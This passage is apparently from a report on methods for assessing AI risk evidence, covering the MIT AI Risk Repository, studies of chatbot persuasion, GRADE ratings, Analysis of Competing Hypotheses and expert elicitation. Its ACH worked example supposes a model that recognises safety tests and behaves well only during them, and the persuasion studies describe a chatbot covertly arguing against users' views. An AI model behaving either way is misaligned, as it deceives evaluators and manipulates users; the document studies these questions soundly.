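Screening is only part of the work of keeping a review up to date. *Systematic online living evidence summaries* reports that each update can take as much work as the original review. It describes a review of pain research whose team searched again after three years and found 11,000 new publications. Some teams now use language models for part of the screening. Even the IPCC, with thousands of contributors, cites a shrinking share of the climate literature. The Covid-19 tests measured how fast volunteers can screen during an emergency that everyone cares about, not how much work it takes to maintain a review for years. A government that commissions a continually updated review on AI should budget for permanent staff.

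### The MIT AI Risk Repository

The best-known attempt to apply systematic review methods to AI risk as a whole is *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), a database at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The team set out to collect every published classification of AI risks and combine them into one. They registered a protocol and, on 4 April 2024, searched the bibliographic database Scopus and seven preprint servers.

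The searches and expert suggestions produced 17,288 distinct records. Two people screened them with software that learns from each decision and moves the most promising unread records to the top. They stopped when several conditions were met, including 50 irrelevant records in a row, which left 9,343 records unread. The team already knew of four relevant papers, and the software ranked one of them several thousand places down. They recovered it by switching to a different ranking model.

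Forty-three documents qualified. Database searches found 21 of them, and the team found 13 more by following citations and nine through experts. A review that relied on search terms alone would have missed about half of the material. Other AI reviews run the same risk, because people in this field use many different words for the same thing.

Slattery and colleagues then copied every risk category from each document word for word. They sorted the entries both by cause (who or what causes the harm, whether it is intentional, and when it occurs) and by type of harm, using seven domains with 24 subdomains. One person coded each entry, though the team acknowledges that double coding would have reduced errors.

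The MIT AI Risk Repository grew from about 770 entries in August 2024 to more than 1,700 in December 2025, according to its *Repository Update* (2025), and the paper's March 2026 version counts 1,725 from 74 documents. Each entry is a risk category from one document, so an official who read this growth as a doubling of the dangers would be mistaken. If 20 writers each list privacy, the total rises by at least 20. The total also depends on how finely writers divide their subject. The nine documents added in April 2025 brought about 600 entries, or 67 each on average, while the 13 added in December 2024 brought about 300, or 23 each.

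Slattery and colleagues attribute 42% of the coded entries to AI systems and 38% to human decisions, and suggest that regulators could use such shares to design interventions. But the shares describe what writers chose to list. A regulator who divided a budget in those proportions would be matching how often writers list each cause, not how often the harms occur or how large they are.

Slattery and colleagues state that they could not capture the likelihood or severity of risks. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, which runs the repository, refers users to a separate expert survey on which risks matter most. The repository also does not rate the evidence behind each entry, so a well-documented harm looks the same as a speculative one.

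The taxonomy works well as a checklist. The average document covers eight of its 24 subdomains, and only 7% of the documents mention risks from many AI systems interacting, so an official can use the list to find what a national strategy has left out. Its coverage will weaken with time, however, because documents added since the April 2024 search have come from recommendations (122 suggested, 31 accepted), which favour work that the team's contacts already know.

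### Which AI safety questions have had a systematic review?

Some narrower questions have had systematic reviews. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models*, pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants to compare how persuasive language models and human writers are. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026) examines whether people can tell AI-generated content from human work and concludes that they are often unsure. Its reviewers searched only Scopus, read the first 1,200 of more than 20,000 results and could not pool the studies because the methods differed too much. The AI Trials Observatory, a living review released in November 2026, tracks randomised trials of how generative AI affects the accuracy of people's beliefs.

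These reviews all concern how AI affects people's judgments, which researchers can test in many short experiments on volunteers. Far fewer comparable experiments exist on loss of control or biological weapons. A systematic search on those topics would still help by showing officials how little evidence exists, but reviewers would have few results to pool.

Even on persuasion, a synthesis can be misleading. Hölbling and colleagues found practically no difference in persuasiveness between models and humans (0.02 standard deviations, 95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.09). Six months later, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that AI systems were more persuasive than every group of humans tested, including elite competitive debaters.

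Both results could be right. Hackenburg and colleagues tested recent models in live conversation, where the AI wrote 294 words per reply and the debaters wrote 54. When they restricted the AI to the length and speed of human replies, its advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared. Earlier studies that compared written messages may have unintentionally removed the same advantage. Hölbling and colleagues' finding of no difference between AI and humans also doesn't mean that AI fails to persuade, because humans persuade too.

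### Worked example: rating the evidence on political persuasion

If a minister asks whether chatbots can change citizens' political views, a rater using GRADE must split the question into separate claims, because the evidence for each is different.

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters in three US states to use it. After four weeks, they randomly assigned participants to groups. In one group, the chatbot covertly argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The other groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation at the end of the eight weeks.

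The covert arguments moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point in the intended direction, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.6 to 3.7. The open conversation moved it by 21 points (16.9 to 24.9). The chatbot covertly raised the subject in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered it. Low exposure does not fully explain the difference, because Velez and colleagues estimate that even people who received the covert arguments moved by only 0.07 standard deviations, against 0.36 for the open conversation. The covert arguments were also shorter, with a median of 54 words per conversation against 212 in the open one.

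Hackenburg and colleagues ran their experiments with British participants and ten policy issues. A conversation with an AI moved average agreement about 14 points more on a scale from 0 to 100 than a neutral chat did. This is close to the result from Velez and colleagues, who found a movement of 0.49 on a five-point scale, or about 12% of its length. Their headline figure of 21 points isn't directly comparable because it is the change in the share of people who support the policy.

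Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted their participants 5 to 10 months later. Among those who replied, the effect of the AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Because the covert effect was so small, Velez and colleagues cancelled their later follow-up, so they cannot show how long the 21 points lasted.

All this evidence comes from randomised experiments, so each claim starts at high. The ratings below are one reasonable application of GRADE.

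| Claim | Main result | Reasons to lower the rating | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| One open conversation shifts views immediately afterwards | About 12 and 14 points on a 100-point scale | None serious | High |
| The shift lasts for months | 1.9 points (0.4 to 3.3) | Participants lost to follow-up; imprecision | Low |
| Covert arguments in everyday use shift views | 1 point (−1.6 to 3.7) | Indirectness; imprecision | Low |
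| AI persuades better than skilled people in text | 4.6 points more than elite debaters; no difference in Hölbling and colleagues' pooled studies | Inconsistency | Moderate |

The first claim keeps its high rating because two teams in two countries found similar, precise effects. The claim covers only paid participants in text conversations that researchers arranged. If the minister wants to know about election results, a rater should lower the rating for indirectness, since voters seldom hold such conversations by choice. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis that found about 0.5% of American conversations with its Claude chatbot in late September 2026 concerned elections or voting.

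About three in ten of the original participants did not return for the follow-up that tested whether the shift lasts, and the interval around its estimate runs from a negligible effect to one that could decide a close vote.

The covert result has no serious risk of bias. In each group, 81% of participants answered the final survey, and Velez and colleagues disclosed six departures from their registered plan. They added features halfway through to create more openings for the topic, but did so in every group. But they tested only one issue, chosen because opinions on it should be easy to move, and one method, a hidden instruction. A company could also train a model to be persuasive, which might have a larger effect, and the effect would probably be smaller on a more divisive issue.

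A second rater could reasonably disagree about imprecision, the factor on which the two GRADE reviewers had agreed least. If the minister wants to know whether covert persuasion is harmless, an upper limit of 3.7 points is too high to show that it is. If the minister only wants to know whether it is weaker than an open conversation, the interval is precise enough, because 3.7 is far below 16.9, and the rating for that comparison rises to moderate.

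## Do structured analytic techniques improve judgment?

Raters use GRADE when several studies measure the same effect. For many questions about AI risk, the evidence is instead a few clues of different kinds that fit more than one explanation, and reviewers must judge which explanation is more likely. Intelligence analysts regularly face this problem, and their agencies adopted structured analytic techniques to deal with it.

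### Origins and main techniques

Richards Heuer of the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) described Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). ACH favours the explanation with the least evidence against it. Heuer wanted to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports a preferred explanation and play down the rest. Agencies treated such techniques as optional until the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the false assessment that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. A 2004 US law then required analysts to use them, and Britain made similar reforms.

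Three other techniques matter here:

- In a key assumptions check, analysts write down the assumptions behind a judgment and question each one.
- In devil's advocacy, a person or team argues against the prevailing view, whether or not they disagree with it.
- In structured brainstorming, a group generates ideas under set rules, often at the start of a difficult project.

The agencies adopted these techniques because they seemed sensible, with little testing. Artner, Girven and Bruce (2017), in the RAND report *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, found that no agency they contacted routinely measured how the techniques affected the quality of analysis. In a survey of 80 analysts at one US agency for the dissertation *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*, one in three said they never used the techniques. Analysts under time pressure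 were about as likely to use them as others, but those with training used them more.

### An ACH matrix worked by hand

Suppose a developer reports that its new model behaves badly less often in safety tests than the previous version did. Hypothesis 1 (H1) is that the model became safer. Hypothesis 2 (H2) is that the model recognises the tests and behaves well only during them. All the numbers here are invented. The developer retrained the model to reduce the bad behaviour, and based on similar cases, an analyst initially gives H1 a 90% probability and H2 10%. The analyst then receives three pieces of evidence and estimates how likely each would be under each hypothesis. Heuer's method does not define "inconsistent", so this example treats evidence as inconsistent with a hypothesis if its likelihood under that hypothesis is below 0.5.

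| Evidence | Likelihood if H1 is true | Likelihood if H2 is true | Marks against H1 | Marks against H2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rate fell all at once, not over several releases | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| The model's written reasoning mentions possible tests more often than before | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| The fall is smaller in tests that closely resemble real use | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | | | 2 | 0 |

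ACH favours H2, which has no marks against it. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives a different answer. The analyst multiplies each starting probability by the three likelihoods:

- H1: 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.054
- H2: 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.0378

The probability of H1 is 0.054 / (0.054 + 0.0378), or about 59%. The evidence does point towards H2, as ACH indicates, because it is 6.3 times as likely under H2 as under H1. But the matrix leaves out the starting odds of 9 to 1 in favor of H1, which outweigh the evidence. ACH also ranks the hypotheses without giving their probabilities. An official may well want to act on a 41% chance that the model only behaves well in tests, even though H1 is more likely.

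The analyst has to check whether the clues are independent. If the third clue only reflects the same behaviour as the second, it adds no information, and the probability of H1 is 71%. An analyst who overlooks this will get the wrong answer from Bayes' rule too, but ACH has no step that prompts the check.

The usual ACH scale runs from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent), and the analyst adds up only the negative scores. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy*, show that this ignores supporting evidence. If one hypothesis scores 2, 2, 2, 2 and −2 on five pieces of evidence and another scores 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1, ACH favours the second, although four of the five pieces strongly support the first. They suggest that the rule misapplies the philosopher Karl Popper's point that evidence can refute a general law but never prove it. One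 bad transcript does not refute "this model became safer" in the way that one black swan refutes "all swans are white".

Small differences in how analysts use the scale can also reverse the result. Suppose three analysts agree that five pieces of evidence count mildly against hypothesis A and three count somewhat more strongly against hypothesis B. All three score each piece against A at −1, for a total of −5. The first analyst uses −2 readily, scores B at −6 and favours A. The second gives B two scores of −2 and one of −1, which produces a tie. The third reserves −2 for extreme cases, scores B at −3 and favours B.

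### Experiments on ACH

The most informative test involved 50 British intelligence analysts with an average of 14 months' experience. Mandel and colleagues published one set of results, and Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, published another from the same analysts, so the two papers count as one experiment. Half of the analysts, chosen at random, took a half-day course in analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) and then used the method on a test problem. The other half worked as they liked and took the course afterwards.

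The problem concerned a captive from a fictional region with four tribes, which made up 5%, 20%, 30% and 45% of the population. Analysts learned 12 facts about the captive and how common each trait was in each tribe, then gave the probability that the captive belonged to each tribe. Assuming the traits are independent, Bayes' rule gives 8%, 15%, 46% and 31%. The researchers measured error as the average gap between an analyst's four probabilities and these figures.

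| Measure | ACH | No set method |
|---|---|---|
| Average error | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| Sum of the four probabilities (should be 1) | 1.77 | 1.54 |
| Picked the most likely tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
| Used the tribes' shares of the population | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Correlation between rated and actual usefulness of the clues | 0.68 | 0.17 |
| Checked whether the conclusion would survive a change in assumptions | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
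| Final conclusion matched the analyst's own scoring | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |

ACH did not improve accuracy in the experiment. The other group was slightly more accurate, but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.14), and the experiment was too small to tell. Detecting a difference of that size four times out of five would take about 85 analysts in each group. The ACH group was much better at recognising which clues were useful, but those who did this well were no more accurate than the rest.

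Both groups did badly. By the same measure, an analyst who ignored every clue and answered 25% four times would have had an error of 0.135. Copying the population shares would have given an error of 0.095, less than half that of either group. Nothing in ACH drew attention to those shares, and most of its users overlooked them.

The experiment tested ACH as analysts use it after half a day's training, which is not quite the method Heuer described. Only five of the 25 analysts counted inconsistent evidence alone, as the method requires, while 19 weighed evidence on both sides. That requirement is the hardest part of ACH to justify, and ignoring it may have improved the method, which would weaken any defense of ACH that blames the result on poor training.

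Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, used messier evidence. They asked 227 Canadian graduates, recruited online, whether graffiti suspects were gang members or street artists. Each case had a background check with a verdict in words, such as "likely", and two informants of varying reliability. The cases had no correct answers, so they checked whether the judgments were consistent with each other and with each participant's own reading of the evidence.

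ACH brought no benefit on any test. When participants saw the same case with the two labels swapped, ACH users' answers differed by an average of 0.22, compared with 0.18 for the others, a gap just short of statistical significance. Evidence that an ACH user considered no better than a coin toss still moved the ACH scores about a third as far as conclusive evidence did. But these participants were not analysts, and they learned ACH from one slide and instructions within the task, so the study is weak evidence about experienced users.

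Karvetski and Mandel also summarise two experiments. Whitesmith (2019) found that ACH did not reduce confirmation bias or the effect of the order in which people see evidence. Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin (2020) asked people acting as analysts for probabilities before and after they used ACH. After ACH, the participants' judgments were less coherent and the group averages were less accurate. Users also tended to treat two perfectly correlated clues as independent.

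Older results are more mixed. In 2000 Robert Folker of the US Air Force tested structured methods on analysts in military intelligence centres. According to Artner and colleagues, structured hypothesis testing markedly improved accuracy in one of his two experiments and had little effect in the other. The Federation of American Scientists' *Rethinking Intelligence Analysis* (2006) presented this work as a case for more structure. In a study of 24 people by Lehner and colleagues (2008), ACH reduced confirmation bias only among participants without analytic experience, partly because the experienced group was less biased to begin with.

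The evidence that ACH fails to help is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it does harm. David Mandel, a Canadian defence scientist, co-wrote most of the negative studies, so replications by other teams would strengthen the case. But Whitesmith separately reached a similar conclusion, and no large experiment suggests that ACH helps.

### Other techniques

Less rigid procedures may do better. Stromer-Galley and colleagues (2021), in *Flexible versus structured support for reasoning*, compared unaided reasoning, a technique with a fixed order of steps, and TRACE, a flexible technique used in a web application. Graduates recruited online reasoned best with TRACE. The study scored the quality of their reasoning, not whether their conclusions were correct. The researchers also designed TRACE themselves, so an independent replication would be useful.

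*Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs* is more favourable to the established techniques. It systematically reviewed a random sample from a large body of research and found moderate to strong evidence for ACH, brainstorming and devil's advocacy. But it also found that weighing evidence seems to matter more than seeking evidence against a hypothesis, which undermines ACH's central rule. A 2017 article by Stephen Coulthart reached a similar verdict on ACH, which Mandel and colleagues reject because the underlying studies were small, often lacked suitable control groups and almost never measured accuracy.

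The dissertation's findings on brainstorming are a more useful guide to how groups should work. Face-to-face collaboration made people less creative, and a small experiment with 21 graduate students suggested the same. A panel that wants a broad list of AI risks should probably have its members write their own lists before they meet.

The evidence on devil's advocacy is mixed. The dissertation concludes that conflict tends to improve analysis, but Artner and colleagues cite academic studies in which a devil's advocate did not make people genuinely re-examine their assumptions and sometimes increased their confidence in the favoured view. Both findings could be true if real disagreement helps more than assigned disagreement, because a group can dismiss an objection it knows the speaker does not believe. If so, an assessment panel would do better to recruit people who hold the minority view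 than to appoint someone to argue it.

Using scenarios, as intelligence agencies and the 2026 *International AI Safety Report* do, may even make predictions worse. Artner and colleagues cite two experiments by the psychologist Philip Tetlock in which people who developed scenarios predicted less accurately. Heuer and Randolph Pherson, who co-wrote a later handbook, replied that agencies use scenarios to prepare policymakers for several futures, not to predict one. That defence is fair as long as readers don't mistake a vivid scenario for a likely one.

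The case for the remaining technique, the key assumptions check, rests mostly on examples. Artner and colleagues describe a CIA paper that identified four assumptions behind a widely shared judgment, weighed the evidence for each and considered what would follow if it were wrong. They thought the paper was useful for specialists but poorly suited to a senior reader who wants a single projection.

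### Correcting and averaging judgments

In the experiment with British analysts, two simple calculations after the analysts had finished improved accuracy far more than ACH did. Mandel and colleagues first made each analyst's probabilities add up to 1. If an analyst gives four exclusive possibilities 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, the total is 0.2 too high. Subtracting 0.05 from each gives 0.15, 0.25, 0.35 and 0.25, the closest set that adds up to 1. This cut the average error across all 50 analysts from 0.23 to 0.15 and almost eliminated the difference between the ACH group and the others. Dividing each probability by the total instead worked slightly better (0.13).

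Mandel and colleagues then averaged the corrected answers of all 50 analysts, which cut the error to 0.09, 61% below the original figure. Most of the benefit came from averaging just three people. They caution that averaging random answers, corrected in the same way, reduced the error by a similar amount. Such averages settle near 25% for each tribe, which is closer to the truth than most single random guesses. But averaging the analysts' answers also put the four tribes in a more accurate order, which did not happen with random answers, so the analysts had some real knowledge that their individual errors were hiding.

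These gains come from one problem with one set of correct answers. Averaging takes little effort, but it does not replace a good starting estimate, since the final error of 0.09 is barely better than the 0.095 an analyst could have achieved by copying the population shares.

Records of real forecasts can also help correct analysts' judgments. Mandel and Barnes (2014) found that intelligence analysts' strategic forecasts were underconfident, meaning that events they called likely happened even more often than they had said. Moving the probabilities closer to 0 or 1 removed much of this bias. Stastny and Lehner (2018) found that a classified prediction market, in which many analysts forecast the same questions and can see the combined estimate, was substantially more accurate than conventional intelligence forecasts. Formal protocols such as Delphi and IDEA also combine several people's estimates.

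Only some of these corrections can be used for AI risk. Nobody knows how far to adjust experts' probabilities of an AI catastrophe, because there is no record of outcomes to compare them with. Checking that probabilities add up doesn't require such a record, and it addresses a known error. In an earlier experiment by Mandel, the total probability students gave for terrorist attacks was 2.4 times as high when they forecast attacks by al-Qaeda and by others separately as when they forecast all attacks together.

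A panel assessing AI risk could make the same mistake. Suppose its members put the chance of an AI catastrophe this decade at 2%, but then put the chance of one from misuse at 1%, from accidents at 1.5% and from loss of control at 1.5%. If these categories are defined so that they cannot overlap, the chances add up to 4%. Rescaling them would make the numbers consistent, but it would not show whether 2% or 4% is closer to the truth. It would be better to show the members the mismatch and ask them to reconsider.

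### The criticism and the defence

The techniques may add errors as well as remove them. Chang, Berdini, Mandel and Tetlock (2018) coined the term "noise neglect" for the intelligence agencies' failure to consider this. Every cell in a matrix requires a judgment, often on an undefined scale, and analysts who concentrate on filling in the matrix correctly may think less about the subject. A technique can also overcorrect. If analysts are already underconfident, a procedure that keeps reminding them of other possibilities could make them even less confident.

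Supporters reply that accuracy is the wrong test, or at least not the only one. Gustafson argues in *Structured intelligence analysis for the modern military* that the techniques are valuable mainly because they make reasoning easier to examine and defend, even if they improve accuracy only modestly. A written record also lets others review an assessment as events develop. IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, made a similar case when it funded software that helps scattered teams assess evidence and challenge assumptions together.

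The experiment with British analysts partly supports the claim about transparency. All 25 ACH users left a matrix that a reviewer could inspect, while the researchers could check only 16 of the other 25 analysts' conclusions against their scoring. But nine ACH users reached a conclusion that did not match their matrix, so a reader who trusted the matrix would have misunderstood how they decided.

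Artner and colleagues reviewed 63 published intelligence papers from the CIA, Defense Intelligence Agency and National Intelligence Council, and found that those using the techniques covered a wider range of outcomes. Of the 63 papers, 18 used or mentioned at least one technique. This was a small pilot study, and the reviewers could see which papers used a technique. Several of those papers were scenario exercises, which include alternatives by design. The reviewers did not check whether any of the papers proved correct.

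The claim about teamwork has less support. Heuer argued that a shared matrix helps a group locate its disagreements and discuss them without making them personal, but Dhami and colleagues note that there is little evidence for this. In the main study of groups, all nine teams of three students received a version of ACH, so the study could not show whether ACH helped. Confirmation bias remained in every team.

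A stronger objection to the experiments is that their problems are too simple. Real analysts seldom know all the possible explanations or receive exact figures for each clue. Mandel and colleagues answer that a method that fails on an easy problem is unlikely to succeed on a harder one. Their argument is persuasive for weighing evidence, but less so for coming up with explanations. The tribe problem listed all four possibilities, so it could not test whether ACH helps analysts think of an explanation they would otherwise have missed. That may be ACH's most valuable effect, and none of these experiments measures it well.

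Some of the techniques' supporters now want to combine them with forecasting. Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro (2026), in *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft*, propose adding numerical probabilities and well-defined forecasting questions to existing techniques instead of replacing them. This would give ACH the probabilities it lacks, but an agency would have to change the scoring rule separately.

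### What this means for AI risk

No published experiment has tested any of these techniques on a question about AI risk, so the case for or against using them on such questions depends on how far the results above apply.

ACH's neglect of starting odds may matter less for AI, because often nobody knows them. In the worked example, the conclusion depends heavily on the 90% starting probability of H1, which the analyst could hardly defend to within ten points. The same three pieces of evidence give the following results:

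| Starting probability that the model became safer | Probability after the evidence |
|---|---|
| 50% | 14% |
| 80% | 39% |
| 90% | 59% |
| 95% | 75% |

ACH and Bayes' rule agree on the more likely hypothesis whenever the starting probability is below about 86%. Even so, a panel would do better to publish a table like this than an ACH score, because readers could see how much the result depends on the starting probability and substitute their own.

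Double counting is probably a greater danger in AI risk analysis than in the experiments. Developers run many tests on their own models, and ten results from the same test system may share one flaw. An analyst who gives each result its own row in a matrix will count that flaw ten times. Grouping the results by source before scoring them would reduce the problem.

A useful trial would ask teams questions that researchers have already settled, such as whether a model's high benchmark score came from having seen the answers in training, and give them only the evidence that was public on a certain date before the questions were settled. The questions would have to be obscure or recent enough that participants did not already know the answers. Some teams would use ACH, others a flexible technique, and others ordinary discussion. The organisers would also average the separate estimates of people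 who never met. Brier scores would measure accuracy. To test the claim about transparency, officials who had not taken part could try to reconstruct each team's reasoning from its report.

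## Do expert elicitation protocols produce accurate probabilities?

In the experiment with British intelligence analysts, averaging several people's estimates improved accuracy far more than Analysis of Competing Hypotheses did. Expert elicitation protocols turn averaging into a formal procedure by specifying what to ask the experts, whether they may talk to each other and how to combine their answers. The four main protocols are Delphi, IDEA, the Sheffield framework (SHELF) and Cooke's classical model.

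Researchers designed expert elicitation protocols to counter known errors in unaided estimates. One is anchoring, in which a number a person has just heard pulls their estimate toward it. In *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, the statistician O'Hagan (2019) describes asking about 180 people on training courses about the number of Muslims the 2011 census counted in England and Wales. Half were first asked for the probability that the number was above 8 million, and half for the probability that it was above 2 million. Each group then answered the other question. People who saw the 8 million figure first gave higher probabilities on both questions.

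Another error is overconfidence. In some studies, as few as 65% of people's 95% ranges contained the true value. Morgan's *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation* gives an example from physics. For more than two decades, the uncertainty ranges physicists published for the recommended speed of light excluded the best value measured since.

### What the experts do in each protocol

In Delphi, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, the experts usually never meet. Each receives the same briefing and privately writes down an estimate with reasons. A facilitator circulates an anonymous summary, including the arguments for unusually high or low answers, and the experts revise their estimates. This repeats until the answers settle, and the organisers then average them. A three-round study typically takes three to four months, according to *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz,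 2026). When the European Food Safety Authority first tried an email version that asks for probabilities, it was clear from the answers that the experts had either not read the instructions or not understood them.

The IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) cuts Delphi to two rounds and gives discussion a larger role. For each question, each expert gives a low value, a high value, a best estimate, and their confidence that the truth lies between the low and high values. The organisers rescale all the ranges to the same confidence level so that the experts can compare them. For example, if an expert gives a best estimate of 40, a low value of 30 and a confidence of 60%, the low end of their 80% range becomes 40 − 10 × 80/60, or about 27. The experts then see each other's answers without names, discuss their reasons, and privately answer again. The organisers average the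 second set of answers without requiring the experts to agree.

A SHELF workshop brings together four to eight experts, usually for a day. O'Hagan, who helped develop the method, ran one for the UK Department of Health in 2014 on how many long-term illnesses people aged 85 and over would have in 2035. Five experts spent the morning on training and a dossier of the evidence. Each then privately wrote down the lowest and highest plausible values. The facilitator asked them to imagine a report that the true value lay just outside their range, and anyone who would have believed it had to widen the range. The experts next chose a median, which the true value is equally likely to be above or below, and quartiles, which split each half into two equally likely parts. They then revealed their answers, discussed the differences and agreed on what a rational, impartial observer would believe after listening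 to them.

In the classical model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke and colleagues proposed in the 1980s, experts individually answer the questions of interest and a set of seed questions. The experts do not know the answers to the seed questions, but the organisers do or soon will. Experts who do well on the seed questions get more weight in the final average.

The main dispute is whether experts should try to agree. Discussion lets them share what they know, but a senior or forceful person can dominate the group, and the wish for consensus can make the result overconfident. A weighted average avoids these problems, though it may describe a view that no expert holds. O'Hagan doubts that people can judge the extreme values that experts usually have to state in Cooke's method. In a small exercise, one group gave a journey time they were 95% sure a taxi would not exceed, and another gave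 a time they were "almost sure" about. Both averaged about 90 minutes. SHELF therefore relies on medians and quartiles.

### How Cooke's model scores an expert

For each seed question, the expert gives three values, called the 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles. These imply a 5% chance that the truth lies below the first value, a 45% chance that it lies between the first and second, 45% between the second and third, and 5% above the third. If these probabilities are accurate, the true values should fall into the four bins in the proportions p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05) over many questions. With ten seed questions, the organisers calculate the observed proportions s.

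They measure the gap between the two with I = Σ s × ln(s/p), summed over the four bins, which is zero when the proportions match. The calibration score is the probability that a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom exceeds 2 × N × I, where N is the number of seed questions. This is roughly the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would show a gap at least this large through luck.

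If the true values for ten questions fall into an expert's four bins in the proportions 0.1, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1, then I = 0.2 × ln(0.1/0.05) + 0.8 × ln(0.4/0.45) = 0.044, so 2NI = 0.89 and the calibration score is 0.83. This is the highest score possible with ten questions, because a perfect score would require half a true value in each outer bin. For an expert with proportions 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3, I is 0.75, 2NI is 15.0 and the score is about 0.002.

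The information score rewards narrow ranges. For each question, the organisers take the smallest interval that contains every expert's quantiles and the true value, and add a 10% margin. They then compare each expert's distribution with one spread evenly over this interval, on either a linear or a logarithmic scale. If p is the probability the expert gives to each bin and r is the fraction of the interval that the bin covers, the score is Σ p × ln(p/r), averaged over the questions.

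Each expert's weight is proportional to their calibration score multiplied by their information score. Experts who score below a cut-off on calibration get no weight. The organisers choose the cut-off that gives the combined answer the best score on the seed questions.

Suppose the true values for ten questions are 10, 30, 40, 47, 49, 51, 53, 58, 62 and 90. To keep the example simple, each of three experts repeats their own quantiles for every question, and the interval is always 0 to 100.

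| | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantiles (5%, 50%, 95%) | 20, 50, 80 | 35, 50, 65 | 45, 50, 55 |
| Proportions in the four bins | 0.1, 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 | 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.1 | 0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 |
| Calibration score | 0.83 | 0.31 | 0.002 |
| Information score | 0.23 | 0.79 | 1.76 |
| Product | 0.187 | 0.249 | 0.003 |
| Weight, no cut-off | 43% | 57% | 1% |
| Weight, cut-off at 0.05 | 43% | 57% | 0% |

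Expert C gave the narrowest ranges and would get a third of the weight in a plain average. Here C gets almost none, because C's information score is only eight times A's, while A's calibration score is more than 400 times C's. When two experts are both passably calibrated, however, the one with narrower ranges can get more weight, even with slightly worse calibration. B's ranges missed three of the ten true values and A's missed two, but B gets more weight because B's ranges are narrower.

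The weights are also sensitive to single answers. If the second true value had been 36 instead of 30, B's calibration score would have risen to 0.83 and B's weight to 78%. In real studies, removing one seed question can change an expert's calibration score by a factor of three or more (Colson and Cooke 2017, *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*).

### Do the weights beat a plain average?

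Most experts are poorly calibrated on their own. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) compiled 49 studies in which 530 experts answered 580 seed questions from their own fields. About three-quarters of the experts had a calibration score below 0.05, the usual threshold for rejecting a statistical hypothesis.

Weighting by performance scores better than a plain average on the seed questions used to set the weights, but that is an easy test. Colson and Cooke took 33 of these studies, set the weights from 80% of the seed questions and scored the result on the rest, repeating this for every possible split. Performance weights had the higher combined score (calibration times information) in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least that lopsided would occur about once in 1,000 times.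 Cooke and colleagues found the same in 42 of the 49 studies in the larger set.

Performance weighting's advantage comes from narrower ranges. The plain average was slightly better calibrated in the 49 studies, with a mean score of 0.54 against 0.43. An assessor with perfectly accurate ranges would average 0.5, so both did well. But in the 33 studies, performance weighting roughly doubled the information score, which corresponds to ranges about half as wide. An engineer choosing between designs may accept slightly worse calibration in exchange for narrower ranges. That trade-off is less attractive to an official worried about an extreme outcome, for whom a range that is too narrow is the more dangerous mistake.

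The gain depended mostly on the best expert in the panel, since weighting can only give good judges more weight if the panel contains some. Where that expert's calibration score was above 0.5, performance weights typically had twice the combined score of a plain average. Where it was below 0.5, the gain was about 20%. In one of the 33 studies, performance weights did better than the plain average on the questions used to set them, but had less than half its combined score on the others.

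### Clemen's objection

The doubt about new questions goes back to Clemen's (2008) *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, and Cooke (2008) agreed that it was the most important issue Clemen raised. Clemen left out one seed question at a time, set the weights from the others and predicted the missing answer. Performance weights did better in nine of 14 studies, a result that could easily be due to chance. Lin and Cheng used the same approach and found a significant advantage in a set of 28 studies but not in a set of 40.

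Cooke replied that this test is biased against performance weights. For example, one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of heads, another gives it 20%, and it lands heads five times in ten. The experts are equally wrong, so they get equal weight and the combined forecast is 50%. If the test removes one tail, the remaining five heads and four tails are four times as likely under the first expert's forecast, so that expert gets four-fifths of the weight. The combined forecast of heads rises to 68%, which leaves 32% for the missing tail. A removed head also gets 32%, for the same reason. Over ten tosses, giving each result 32% instead of 50% makes the model look almost 90 times worse than it is.

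The bias is real, and repeatedly setting weights from 80% of the questions is a better test because it leaves out a different set each time. But the coin example also shows that one observation can move the weights a lot, which is a weakness of the method as well as of the test.

Clemen also asked whether the scoring gives experts a reason to report their true beliefs on each question. According to Colson and Cooke, honest answers earn the best expected score when the number of seed questions is large, so this may not hold for a panel with ten.

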